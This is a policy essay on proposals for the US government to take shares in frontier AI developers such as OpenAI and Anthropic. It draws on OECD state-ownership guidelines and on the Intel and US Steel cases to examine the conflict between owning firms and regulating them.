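# Separating the state's role as owner from its role as regulator of AI firms

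## Why governments may become both owners and regulators of AI firms

Governments regulate every firm in their territory but own shares in rather few. If a state acquired shares in a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, it would be both the company's regulator and a part owner. This could now happen in the United States. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has discussed giving the federal government 5% of the company, and President Donald Trump has said that he might take stakes in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Trump's administration also asks to review these companies' models before release, decides which foreigners may use them, and buys their services.

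### Owning a firm and regulating it

A share in a company usually gives its holder a vote on matters such as who sits on the board, a part of any dividends, and the right to sell the share at the market price. A ministry that holds 5% of a firm has in principle the same rights as a pension fund that holds 5%. The state's ownership function is to hold shares and use these rights. Shareholders ordinarily want the firm to become more valuable, though states sometimes have unusual aims, such as jobs in a particular region.

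The state's regulatory function is to make, apply and enforce rules for firms in a market. This power comes from law and applies to a firm whether or not the state owns any of it. A regulator often has to make decisions that reduce a firm's profits. A safety test that delays a product by two months costs the developer two months of sales, and most of the people the test protects own no shares in the developer. The regulator also has to deal with the firm's competitors, who would welcome a longer delay.

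People in the debate use "stake" to mean both ownership and regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "the government and the public needs to have a stake", in a clip that Rupar (2026) posted, and gave this as the reason Anthropic had supported regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, uses the word to mean shares. Both regulation and shares give the public some influence over a developer, but only shares give the public a reason to want the developer's value to rise.

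### What a government can do to an AI developer

The first power the government can use over a new model is to test it for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computers, and ask or order the developer to delay its release. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day review before release. The review is voluntary, but companies may find a White House request hard to refuse. OpenAI delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model that month after such a request.

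Export controls are more legally binding. They let the Commerce Department decide which foreigners may receive a technology, and the department can license transfers that the controls would otherwise forbid. The controls can also restrict access within the United States. When the department applied them to two Anthropic models in June, the ban covered the company's foreign employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*.

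Competition law lets authorities block a merger or sue over an agreement between rivals. Liability rules determine who pays when a model does harm. Legislatures can widen a developer's liability or cap it, and a cap is worth money to every shareholder. After an accident or a security breach, investigators can demand records and seek penalties. When TIME reporters asked Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) had breached federal websites, he said the companies could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

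Procurement fits awkwardly on this list because the government acts as a customer, and customers can ordinarily choose their suppliers. But a customer this large can seriously harm a firm. According to Reuters' *Anthropic talking to the Trump administration about its next AI model* (2026), the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using the company's tools. A federal judge struck down the label in August and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

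Nearly all of these powers leave much to officials' judgment. The June letter that imposed the export controls on Anthropic cited national security but gave no specific rationale. When officials don't have to explain their decisions, outsiders have trouble telling a fair decision from a favour, even if the government owns no shares in any company.

### From a wealth fund to an offer of shares

The proposal for a government stake came from a developer. Altman pitched it to Trump in early 2025 and periodically raised it with officials after that, according to NOTUS reporting summarised in The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*. The talks centred on companies giving the government shares voluntarily, without the government buying any. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a related idea, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and distribute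 the gains to citizens, including those with no money in financial markets (Quartz, 2026). Shares from the developers themselves are an obvious candidate for such a fund's initial assets.

Trump confirmed on Friday 5 June that he was interested in the US owning stakes in top AI labs and had already spoken to the companies. "There are concepts where pieces could be given to the American public," he told reporters on Air Force One, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would take half the stock of the largest AI firms through a one-time tax. Trump's cabinet had not settled where the shares should go. According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for Americans under 18, while Commerce Secretary Howard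 Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, which the state would own. With a state fund, somebody in government has to vote the shares and decide when to sell them, whereas the government may keep little of the owner's role if the shares end up in millions of private accounts.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed handing the government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share of its equity to a vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which pays the state's residents a yearly dividend out of oil wealth, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* relates. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in its March funding round, so the arithmetic is

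0.05 × $852 billion = $42.6 billion.

That is a paper figure, based on the price that a limited group of investors agreed on in one private round. OpenAI is also losing money, and Lichtenberg reports that its internal documents project a loss of $14 billion for 2026 alone. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the person who described the talks called them very preliminary.

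### How the other companies answered

Other technology companies mostly did not embrace the idea of government stakes. For *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), Reuters asked Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, for comment, and none responded immediately. Semafor reported that executives at Microsoft and Meta had already "turned a cold shoulder" to government stakes in June. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said he had not discussed the idea with the White House. One AI lobbyist doubted that any company, including those that had spoken favorably of the idea, would make a real effort to bring it about.

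Anthropic's position is less clear. A source told Freifeld and Alper of Reuters that the company and the administration had not discussed a stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* points out that this denial rests on one unnamed person, and it seems to conflict with Trump's remark in June that he had spoken to "the companies". Anthropic did not oppose the general aim, and its own policy framework that month mentioned sovereign wealth funds and capital accounts for citizens. Rao (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the company made this pledge in October, while it prepared to list on the stock market. The percentage matches OpenAI's offer. Whether such a pledge makes the state an owner depends on who holds the shares and who votes them.

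### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

No agreement over OpenAI's shares has become public. Trump last commented directly on the matter in an interview on 28 September. He ruled out nationalising the frontier developers. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in the chipmaker Intel, he said, "I might. Maybe I could do that." He also repeated his dislike of AI regulation, which he thinks can "put you out of business", according to TIME's transcript (2026).

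Since then, Trump's attention seems to have moved along the supply chain. On 24 November, he said that he had considered government ownership of part of Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". He added that Nvidia had received no proposal. EconoTimes' *Trump Raises Prospect of U.S. Government Ownership in Nvidia* (2026) appeared two days later, when nobody had disclosed an amount or a percentage. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a record offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Anyone can now see from the share price how a regulatory decision affects the company's value.

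The law may be a bigger obstacle than the companies' reluctance. The government acquired its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking, but Axios judged that a deal with the AI developers would probably need a new act of Congress. Republican senators received the idea poorly in June, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher". The decision may well fall to the Congress elected in November, which takes its seats in January 2027.

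### The case for the stake, and the objection

Supporters of government stakes in AI firms argue that they would spread the gains from AI more widely. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), Altman thinks a financial stake for the public is the best way to share those gains. Trump put it more bluntly in the quote that Hale (2026) used as a headline, *'It would make 'em rich'*. Patterson and Mallaby explain the reasoning more fully in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. The richest 1% of Americans own nearly a third of the country's wealth, and the bottom half own about 2.5%. If AI raises the return on capital and makes a lot of labour obsolete, its owners will collect most of the profit, and a public stake would give the public some of it. A gift of shares would also cost the Treasury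 no cash.

Some commentators question the offer. Sebastian Mallaby, one of the podcast's hosts, thinks Altman wants to signal to investors that the government is on OpenAI's side before the company sells shares to the public. Morin (2026), writing in a newsletter, rejects the comparison with Alaska because that state already owned the oil that funds its residents' dividend, whereas the public's ownership here would come from a payment by the firms that the government regulates. Others ask why the government should not simply tax the companies. Supporters can reply that a sceptical Congress would have to approve a tax, but it would probably have to approve the stake as well.

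Citing critics quoted by NOTUS, The Next Web writes that a government that owned part of an AI firm would be "both shareholder and referee". In Axios's example, a government with a 5% stake in OpenAI would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Mallaby worries that a government might want to help a company because it owns part of it, even when doing so goes against national security.

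Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Semafor that he expects no dividends "in any normal sense" from AI firms for a very long time. If so, the public gains only when the share price rises. This sharpens the conflict between owning and regulating, because a delayed release or a new liability rule can push the price down. A 5% holding in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion, so a 10% fall in the company's value would take about $4.3 billion off it. The holding would equal well under 1% of annual federal spending, which may be too little to change government policy as a whole. It might still influence the officials who negotiated the stake and have to defend its results. Lutnick has already worked on both ownership and regulation. He has negotiated government shareholdings in other companies, he had a preferred design for the AI stakes, and Trump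 put him in charge of the export controls on Anthropic.

A government's shareholdings affect whom it might favour as a regulator. If it holds shares only in OpenAI, it might favour OpenAI over Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Altman's plan for it to hold an equal percentage of every leading developer would remove most of this risk, but the stakes would still differ in value. At Anthropic's June valuation, 5% of the company was worth about $48 billion, somewhat more than 5% of OpenAI. The government might also favour the leading developers as a group over companies outside it and over people whom a badly tested model could harm.

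If a government owns part of one or more frontier AI developers, can its officials make the same decisions they would make if it owned no shares? These officials decide on model testing and release, export licences, mergers, liability rules, incident investigations and public contracts. The government's stake could affect both how they treat those developers relative to rivals and how they weigh the developers' interests against the public's.

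## What counts as state ownership of an AI firm

The best-known international standard for governments that own companies is a set of guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Ministers from its member countries approved the current version in May 2024. The guidelines are not binding, and they apply only to companies that meet the OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise (SOE). A 5% government stake in OpenAI would almost certainly not make it an SOE, even though a steel company in which a government holds a single share may well be one.

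### The OECD's definition

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) defines a state-owned enterprise (SOE) as any undertaking that national law recognises as an enterprise and "in which the state exercises ownership or control". The guidelines cover SOEs that pursue an economic activity, which means offering goods or services that a private firm could in principle offer for profit. Any company that sells access to AI models does this, so the hard part is deciding whether the state owns or controls the company.

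The OECD counts a company as a state-owned enterprise (SOE) if a state directly holds more than half of it, with no further condition. Smaller or indirect holdings count only "provided that control exists". On a literal reading, an AI developer would be an SOE if a government directly held 51% of it, even if those shares carried no votes.

A state most plainly controls a firm when it holds a majority of the voting rights. The OECD's test for this is whether an ownership entity is the ultimate beneficiary of that majority. An ownership entity is the ministry, agency or holding company that exercises the state's rights as a shareholder. Entities that act in concert are counted together, so a government can't avoid the definition by dividing 60% of the votes among three ministries.

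A state without a majority of votes may still have "an equivalent degree of control", which the OECD explains as decisive influence through legal or factual arrangements. The power to appoint most of the board or the chief executive can give a state this influence. So can vetoes over important enough matters and, in exceptional cases, contracts. Control can also come from preferential, long-term use of a substantial part of a company's assets. Because AI developers depend heavily on computing capacity, a government that reserved most of a developer's data centres for its own use for ten years might control the company without holding any shares.

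The OECD sets no percentage for control equivalent to majority ownership and asks governments to consider all the circumstances of each case. A golden share is a share or special right that lets the state veto certain decisions, whatever the size of its holding. Whether it amounts to control depends on how far those powers extend.

### What the definition leaves out

Governments often hold shares through intermediaries. A public pension fund, for example, may own a small stake in every listed company through an asset manager who casts the votes. If the government has assigned its voting rights to the manager and has no other means of control, the OECD does not treat the companies as state-owned enterprises. Under the designs being discussed in Washington, AI developers would be less likely to count as state-owned if a public fund handed its votes to outside managers than if the Commerce Department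 voted the shares itself. The fund would still gain when the developers' share prices rose.

Temporary ownership that arises from a bankruptcy normally doesn't count either, if its duration is limited and well defined. The US Treasury held about 61% of General Motors after the carmaker's 2009 bankruptcy, and the government had lost roughly $10 billion by the time it sold its shares, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). The Treasury always meant to sell but set no firm date, so it is debatable whether the duration was well defined. The exclusion makes sense for corporate governance, since a government has little reason to build a permanent ownership office for a company it will soon sell. But the government also wrote safety and fuel-economy rules for GM and its competitors while it had billions of dollars at risk in GM alone. A government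 that rescued a failing AI developer would likewise have money at risk in one of the companies it regulates.

Under the OECD's definition, influence through "bona fide regulation" would also normally not count as control. Without this exclusion, every closely regulated company would count as state-controlled. The Commerce Department's export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, which was a more drastic interference in its business than most majority shareholders ever make, but Anthropic did not become an SOE. The exclusion covers only regulation in good faith, though the definition contains no test for that. If officials used an export licence to obtain a seat on a developer's board or a say in whom it hired, calling the arrangement regulation would not settle whether the state controlled the developer.

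### Ordinary shareholdings

Suppose a government held exactly half of a developer's voting shares, roughly what Senator Sanders' bill would produce. Half is not a majority, so the state would narrowly miss both the ownership test and the voting test. It would probably have control anyway, because some of the other shareholders don't vote. If holders of 80% of the remaining shares voted, the state would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or about 56%. With the same turnout, a state with 45% of the shares could still outvote everyone else combined. This looks like the kind of "factual" arrangement the OECD has in mind, and it would be hard to argue that the developer was not an SOE.

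OpenAI might be an exception. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. A government with half of the ordinary votes would therefore not choose the board unless the Foundation gave up that right. The government could still acquire control by other means, such as a veto over the budget, but one would have to read the contracts to know whether it had.

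The same structure would give a passive 5% stake in OpenAI even less power than 5% of an ordinary company. The government could not appoint a director or block a decision, and nobody would need its votes. OpenAI would clearly fall outside the OECD's definition unless the agreement included vetoes or other special rights.

State-backed investors already hold stakes of this kind. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI. The French public investment bank Bpifrance has backed Mistral since its first round in 2023. The investors have not published the full terms, but nothing public suggests that any of them has a majority of votes or an equivalent power. All three developers therefore appear to fall outside the definition. A side agreement that gave an investor strong vetoes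 could change that, which is a good reason for states to publish such agreements.

### Intel and the rest of Washington's portfolio

The US government has bought stakes in many companies since early 2025, but no agency publishes an official list. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 40 in late October, while the Council on Foreign Relations counted 43. The council includes deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal development bank, but Cato excludes them because Congress expressly authorised the bank in 2018 to buy minority stakes.

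The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, so neither number is a count of companies in which the government now holds shares. The portfolio has grown quickly. In *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, Hillman (2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion at the end of July, 24 of them made by the Commerce Department.

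Most of these companies are probably not state-owned enterprises. On 22 October, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with four companies, including the fusion developers Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, under which it would take "a minority, non-controlling, non-voting equity stake" in each. A stake on those terms would leave a company far outside the OECD's definition of a state-owned enterprise.

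In August 2025 the government agreed to provide Intel with $8.9 billion in return for up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company. Intel had previously expected to receive the money as grants and other programme payments. It called the holding passive and said that the government would have no board seat and no governance or information rights, but the shares do carry votes. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes an agreement under which the Commerce Department must vote as the board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, where it may vote freely.

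Officials described the government's stake in Intel differently. According to OPB, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said in the week of the deal that the government would hold non-voting shares, but the agreement provides for voting shares. Trump announced that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", in a post quoted in eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*. He was roughly right about the ownership, but the government had promised to let Intel's board direct nearly all of its votes.

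The 9.9% is also out of date. The government receives 158.7 million of the shares only gradually, as it pays Intel for work under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. Intel reported that 143 million of these were still in escrow on 27 June 2026. By then the government had received about 290 million shares, or 5.8% of the roughly 5.04 billion outstanding. Intel then issued about 242 million new shares in August, as Intel's *Form 8-K* (2026) records. If the government has sold nothing, its percentage is now about

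290 million ÷ (5,044 million + 242 million) ≈ 5.5%.

The government's stake in Intel would rise to about 8% if the government received every share still in escrow. Intel is not a state-owned enterprise now and would not become one at that level.

The deal does give the government some influence over strategy through warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. The government can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which manufactures chips, falls below 51%. Using them at the 27 October closing price of $93.74 would have gained the government about $17.7 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. This strongly deters Intel from selling the foundry business, perhaps the most important strategic decision it could make. But deterring one decision is far from having decisive influence over the company, and the government cannot appoint the people who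 run it.

### Special shares in the United States and China

The US government has much more power over US Steel, where it holds one share. It obtained this golden share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president, or an official acting for him, veto certain decisions, including cutting the investment that Nippon promised, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh, transferring production or jobs abroad, and closing some plants. The government may also appoint one independent director. Nippon owns all the ordinary shares, and the Cato Institute notes that the golden share carries "no conventional economic interest".

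Nippon still chooses US Steel's management and most of its board, and the government can't order the company to build a plant or set a price. But investment and plant closures are among a steelmaker's most important decisions. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at its works in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after Lutnick warned that the administration would use the golden share to block it. The OECD accepts that vetoes alone can confer decisive influence, so US Steel probably falls inside the definition, though a reasonable person could put it just outside.

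The state could hold a share of the same kind in an AI developer. Managers would still be free to run the business if the state could only veto moving the company abroad. But a veto over which models the company trained or released would give the state power over its core business, and would probably make the company an SOE even if the state had no claim on its profits.

China has used special management shares in technology companies. The state typically buys about 1% of an important subsidiary and receives rights far out of proportion to that stake. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains the Doubao AI models, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. A similar entity had paid about 10.7 million yuan (roughly $1.5 million) for 1% of a subsidiary of the social network Weibo, with the right to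 appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future financing.

The ByteDance share does not show control by itself, because one director in three is not a majority. Weibo's comes closer to showing control because decisions about content are central to a social network. The OECD examines control at each layer of a corporate group, so a state could control the subsidiary that holds the Chinese licences without controlling the parent company. The finance ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, jointly created the China Internet Investment Fund, which backs the entities that hold the two shares. The regulator therefore helped set up the investor that holds special rights in companies it regulates. It can also issue orders to those companies directly, so it is hard to say how much of the state's influence comes from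 the shares.

### Control and financial interest

The US Steel share gives the government considerable control but no claim on profits, while the Intel shares give it very little control but a large financial stake. Ehsan valued the Intel holding at $40.6 billion on 27 October, counting all 433.3 million shares. The 290 million that the government had received by June were worth about $27 billion at the same price. Three days later, Intel's share price fell by as much as 30.3%, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). A fall of that size takes about $8 billion off a $27 billion holding. An official deciding on an export licence for Intel the following Monday would almost certainly have known about the fall.

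The OECD's definition would cover US Steel before Intel. This is reasonable because the guidelines mostly concern how a state should run its companies, including how it should appoint boards and what it should disclose, and a state without control has little to run. A conflict of interest, however, can arise without control. It occurs when a secondary interest, such as money, risks distorting a judgment that should serve a primary duty, which for a regulator is to apply the rules in the public interest. The government needs only something to gain from a firm's success and some power over the rules that affect it.

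A 5% stake in OpenAI could fall outside the OECD's guidelines, including their call to separate ownership from regulation, and still create the conflict that the separation is meant to prevent. Similar minority stakes can also matter more in one country than in another. France has a stake in Mistral through Bpifrance and helps make the EU rules that Mistral must follow, whereas Qatar, whose fund has a stake in Anthropic, does not decide whether Anthropic may release a model in the United States.

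A government can have a financial interest in a company's success without owning shares in it, for example by taking a cut of its chip export revenue. It can also have a political interest. An administration that has promised to protect steelworkers' jobs has a reason to want US Steel to succeed, even if it receives no dividend.

A sceptic might object that this defines a conflict far too broadly, because governments benefit from the success of almost every large company. The US government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it already has a larger claim on the profits of a developer that pays the full rate than a 5% shareholder would have. On this view, if tax doesn't corrupt regulators, a small shareholding shouldn't either.

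A government that sold all its shares in AI companies would still have a financial interest in the industry's profits, because it taxes them. But a tax on all companies gives the government little reason to prefer one of them. If a decision moves $1 billion of taxable profit from Anthropic to OpenAI, tax receipts stay about the same, but a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would gain.

A shareholding also has a public price, and politicians can claim credit when it rises. Trump has boasted that the government's stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries is worth more than $2 billion, although Ehsan puts it at about $1.8 billion. The stake is only about 7% of the company, including shares the government has yet to receive under a deal announced in October.

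Other companies may react to a small stake even if regulators ignore it. When the government invested in Intel, some analysts wondered whether companies that wanted Trump's favour would order more of Intel's chips, OPB reported. Intel warned investors that the government's shareholding, together with its power over the laws that affect the company, might put off partners in future deals. These predictions don't show that any customer or partner changed its plans. But they describe how a stake could distort competition even if no official makes a biased decision and the government doesn't control the company.

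## The rule that ownership and regulation be kept apart

Since 2005 the OECD has asked governments to separate their role as owners of companies from their role as regulators. This one-sentence recommendation (Guideline III.A in the current text) is not binding. European telecommunications law and the main treaty on nuclear safety contain related rules that do bind governments, but they differ a good deal in what they separate and in the consequences for governments that break them.

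A 5% stake in OpenAI would not fall under Guideline III.A, which covers only state-owned enterprises. But the OECD's reasons for separation mostly don't depend on control, and they apply to a minority shareholder with only small changes.

### Guideline III.A

The OECD recommends "a clear separation" between the state's role as an owner and any of its other work that could affect the markets in which state-owned enterprises operate. It names market regulation and policy-making. In its annotation to the guideline, the OECD says that a state that regulates, makes policy and owns companies becomes "at the same time a major market player and an arbitrator".

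Policy-making comes before regulation. A ministry decides, for instance, whether AI developers should need a licence, or how much they should pay when a model does harm, and then drafts the bill. If that ministry also held shares in a developer, it could raise their value through the bill without interfering in any regulatory case. To satisfy the guideline, a government therefore has to keep the shares away from the people who write AI policy, as well as set up an independent AI regulator.

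The annotation calls for "complete" separation. No government could literally achieve this, because the same cabinet sits above every ministry. Under a more practical sentence in the annotation, the bodies that make policy for an industry or regulate it should be separate from the bodies that own SOEs "in the relevant industry". On this reading, a ministry could own a railway and regulate AI. The US Commerce Department's position is more awkward, because it holds the government's Intel shares and decides which chips American companies may export. This doesn't breach the guideline, but only because Intel is not an SOE.

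Governments often want to use the companies they own to carry out policy, and the OECD treats this as a further reason for separation. Suppose a state told its AI developer to build a minority-language model for schools. If one ministry both set this goal and was responsible for the developer's profits, outsiders, and perhaps the ministry itself, could not tell whether a poor financial result came from bad management or from the language project. The OECD expects "goals confusion" in such cases.

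The annotation extends the separation to public bodies that are clients or main suppliers of an SOE. A defence ministry that owned part of an AI developer would have a reason to buy that developer's models even if a rival's were better. The Pentagon is already both owner and customer in the rare-earth industry. In July 2025 it agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in the miner MP Materials, and in the same deal it guaranteed the company a minimum price and a market for all the magnets from a planned factory for ten years. There may be good strategic reasons for this, but the Pentagon now gains as a shareholder when it pays MP Materials more.

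### Perceived conflicts and permitted contact

The OECD tells governments to take "both perceived and real conflicts of interest" into account. Perceived conflicts matter because outsiders can rarely see an official's motives. If a state held shares only in OpenAI, and its regulator delayed an Anthropic model by two months after a worrying test result, the regulator might be entirely right, but Anthropic would have no good way of knowing whether the shares played a part. Its investors might decide that the market is rigged and put their money elsewhere.

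The OECD guidelines give no test for a perceived conflict, and one could object that this leaves the standard too vague, since a disappointed company can always claim to perceive one. Courts face a similar problem with judges, and many ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would suspect bias. It seems sensible to read the OECD's phrase the same way. A regulator whose own minister votes the shares would probably fail this test, but one in a country where a pension fund holds 0.1% of a developer would pass.

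Even with the roles separated, the annotation allows "necessary co-ordination" between the bodies that make policy and those that own the companies, but it does not define where co-ordination ends and instruction begins. Elsewhere, the guidelines help a little by recommending that the ownership entity keep accurate records of its communication with the companies, and that the state, as a shareholder, get no more information than its shares entitle it to.

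The limit on information is especially useful for AI. Officials who test a model before release learn how capable it is weeks before investors do, and that knowledge is worth money if the developer is publicly traded. If the testers shared it with the officials who manage the government's shares, the government would have an advantage over other shareholders and might be tempted to sell before the regulator announced a delay to the release.

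### A single owner

Under Guideline II.D, which complements III.A, the state should make clear who exercises its ownership rights and centralise them in a single ownership entity. Where that isn't possible, a designated body with a mandate covering the whole of government should co-ordinate the various owners. The ownership entity should be independent or under one minister.

The two guidelines are connected because centralising ownership makes it easier to separate from regulation. If one body holds all the state's shares, the government can make the separation once instead of repeating it in a dozen ministries that each hold shares in the industries they oversee. Centralisation also lets the state gather people who know how to read accounts and choose directors, skills that a safety regulator has little reason to keep on its staff.

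Centralising ownership also has risks. The OECD cautions that pooling large corporate powers in one entity can be dangerous where the rule of law is weak or corruption is common. A holding company can separate managers from ministers, but only if ministers don't treat it as an extension of their office. An entity that held shares in every frontier AI developer would be attractive to any government that wanted to influence the information the public gets from those developers' models. A single owner also doesn't guarantee that ownership is separate from regulation, since a finance ministry could hold all the state's companies, including its banks, and write the banking rules as well.

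### How the text changed

The OECD's corporate governance committee commissioned the guidelines in 2002, when many governments had recently opened their telephone and electricity markets to competition while keeping shares in the old monopolies. The separation rule came first in the 2005 edition, as Guideline I.A, which called for "full administrative separation" of ownership and market regulation. OECD (2015) moved the rule to its present place and called for "administrative and legal" separation. The 2024 edition changed the wording to "complete and transparent".

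The current rule is therefore broader than its predecessors but less exact. The rule itself now covers policy-making, whereas the two earlier editions discussed only industrial policy, and only in the commentary. But it no longer requires legal separation. This may be only a drafting choice, but a government that separated two offices by internal memo could more easily argue under the 2024 wording that it had done what the OECD asked.

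The OECD became firmer in recommending a single owner over the same period. In 2005 it wrote that centralisation "may" help to identify the owner, and since 2015 it has written that the state "should" centralise ownership.

The guidelines' treatment of small shareholdings has also changed. The 2005 preamble stated that many of the guidelines were useful even where the state kept "a relatively small stake", which would cover Intel, or OpenAI under Altman's proposal. The current edition omits this remark and defines control in much more detail. The consultation draft (OECD 2023) would have excluded certain passive holdings below 10% if the state held them through independent managers, but the final text contains no percentage.

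The guidelines have always been a recommendation. Governments that adhere to them agree to "take due account" of them, but no court or tribunal can penalise a government that does not. The OECD relies instead on reviews of individual countries and on periodic reports, the next of which is due in 2029. It probably puts the most pressure on countries that want to join, because it examines their state-owned companies before admitting them.

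A country can also write the rule into its own law, as the Philippines did in 2011 with an act that mandates a "clear separation" of the state's functions. BusinessWorld reported the OECD's finding that the Philippine competition authority could investigate state-owned companies but had not yet taken enforcement action against any. Such a law evidently does not lead to enforcement by itself, though the lack of action doesn't prove favouritism, since the companies may have behaved well.

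### Four degrees of separation

"Separation" can describe very different arrangements. The weakest puts ownership and regulation in different units of the same ministry. France tried this with telephones at the end of the 1980s, when one directorate of the posts and telecommunications ministry ran the network under the name France Télécom and another wrote the rules. The same minister could settle any disagreement between the two. In two 1993 judgments, *Decoster* and *Taillandier*, the EU's Court of Justice held that directorates of the same administration were not independent of each other.

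A government can instead give the two roles to different ministries. In China, a commission known as SASAC owns the parent companies of the three big telephone operators, while the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates them. The regulator's minister gets no credit for the operators' profits, and so has less reason to protect the operators. But both bodies answer to the State Council, China's cabinet, which can make decisions itself whenever it thinks they are important enough, as decisions about frontier AI often would be.

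An agency with legal independence offers more protection. France has used one for telecommunications since 1997. The state and its investment bank Bpifrance together own roughly 23% of Orange, formerly France Télécom, and an office in the economy ministry manages the state's direct holding. Board members of the regulator, Arcep, serve a single six-year term, so they cannot hope for reappointment, and the government cannot dismiss them over a decision it dislikes. The government still proposes the agency's budget and the laws it applies, so a determined minister can still put pressure on it.

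Finally, the regulator may belong to another level of government. Italy's treasury took about 68% of the bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena in a 2017 rescue. The European Central Bank, an EU institution, supervised the bank and decided how much capital it needed. The governor of Italy's central bank is only one of more than twenty members of the ECB's Governing Council. The regulator can also belong to a lower level of government than the owner, as it would if California regulated developers that the federal government partly owned. That is a weaker safeguard, because Congress can override state law.

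These arrangements form a rough ranking, but the details can reverse it. A well-funded regulator inside a ministry whose minister leaves it alone may be more impartial than a nominally independent agency whose chair expects a job at the state-owned company. Legal form mainly determines how hard it is for a government to interfere and how visible the interference will be.

### How far governments comply

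The best survey data come from the OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), which sorts 55 jurisdictions by how they organise ownership.

| Who exercises the state's ownership rights | Jurisdictions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One body for the whole portfolio | 6 | Italy, South Korea, Sweden |
| One body for a large part of it, various ministries for the rest | 11 | France, Finland, Norway |
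| Various ministries, with a co-ordinating department | 12 | India, New Zealand, United Kingdom |
| Two ministries or similar bodies jointly | 7 | Australia, Brazil, Switzerland |
| Two or more bodies with separate portfolios | 4 | Belgium, China, Malaysia |
| Many ministries or other bodies | 15 | Canada, Germany, Japan, United States |

The OECD adds up the first three rows and reports that 53% of jurisdictions have a centralised or co-ordinated model, up from 41% in 2021. This count is generous, because a co-ordinating department leaves formal ownership rights with other ministries. Only 17 of the 55 jurisdictions, or 31%, have put all or a large part of their portfolio under one body. The share with dispersed ownership rose from 17% to 27%, which the OECD attributes partly to newly added jurisdictions and partly to governments that moved away from good practice.

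The survey measures compliance with Guideline II.D much better than compliance with III.A. Chartered Secretary's *OECD Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024), a summary in an Indian professional journal, points out that dispersed ownership makes separation harder. But Germany has an independent telecommunications regulator despite its dispersed ownership. Italy is in the top row of the table even though its economy ministry both owns banks and drafts financial legislation. The table therefore doesn't show how many governments separate regulation from ownership.

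The OECD found that the law treats SOEs much like private firms in 43 of 54 jurisdictions. But equal rules can be enforced unequally, and these surveys are poor at detecting that. Some of the data come from a questionnaire that governments fill in themselves. The OECD checks the answers against the legislation, but acknowledges in its methodology that a country with good laws that it doesn't enforce would still score well.

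Another OECD dataset rates the independence of 130 regulators of energy, electronic communications, rail, air transport and water in 38 countries. Nobody has produced comparable data on the bodies that regulate AI, many of which are only a few years old.

### The binding rule in European telecommunications

The EU made separation compulsory because telephone monopolies were deciding which telephones their competitors could sell. In 1988 the European Commission issued a directive on terminal equipment (telephones and other devices connected to the network). It required member states to give the job of writing technical specifications and approving equipment to a body independent of any company in the business. France asked the Court of Justice to annul this requirement and several other provisions.

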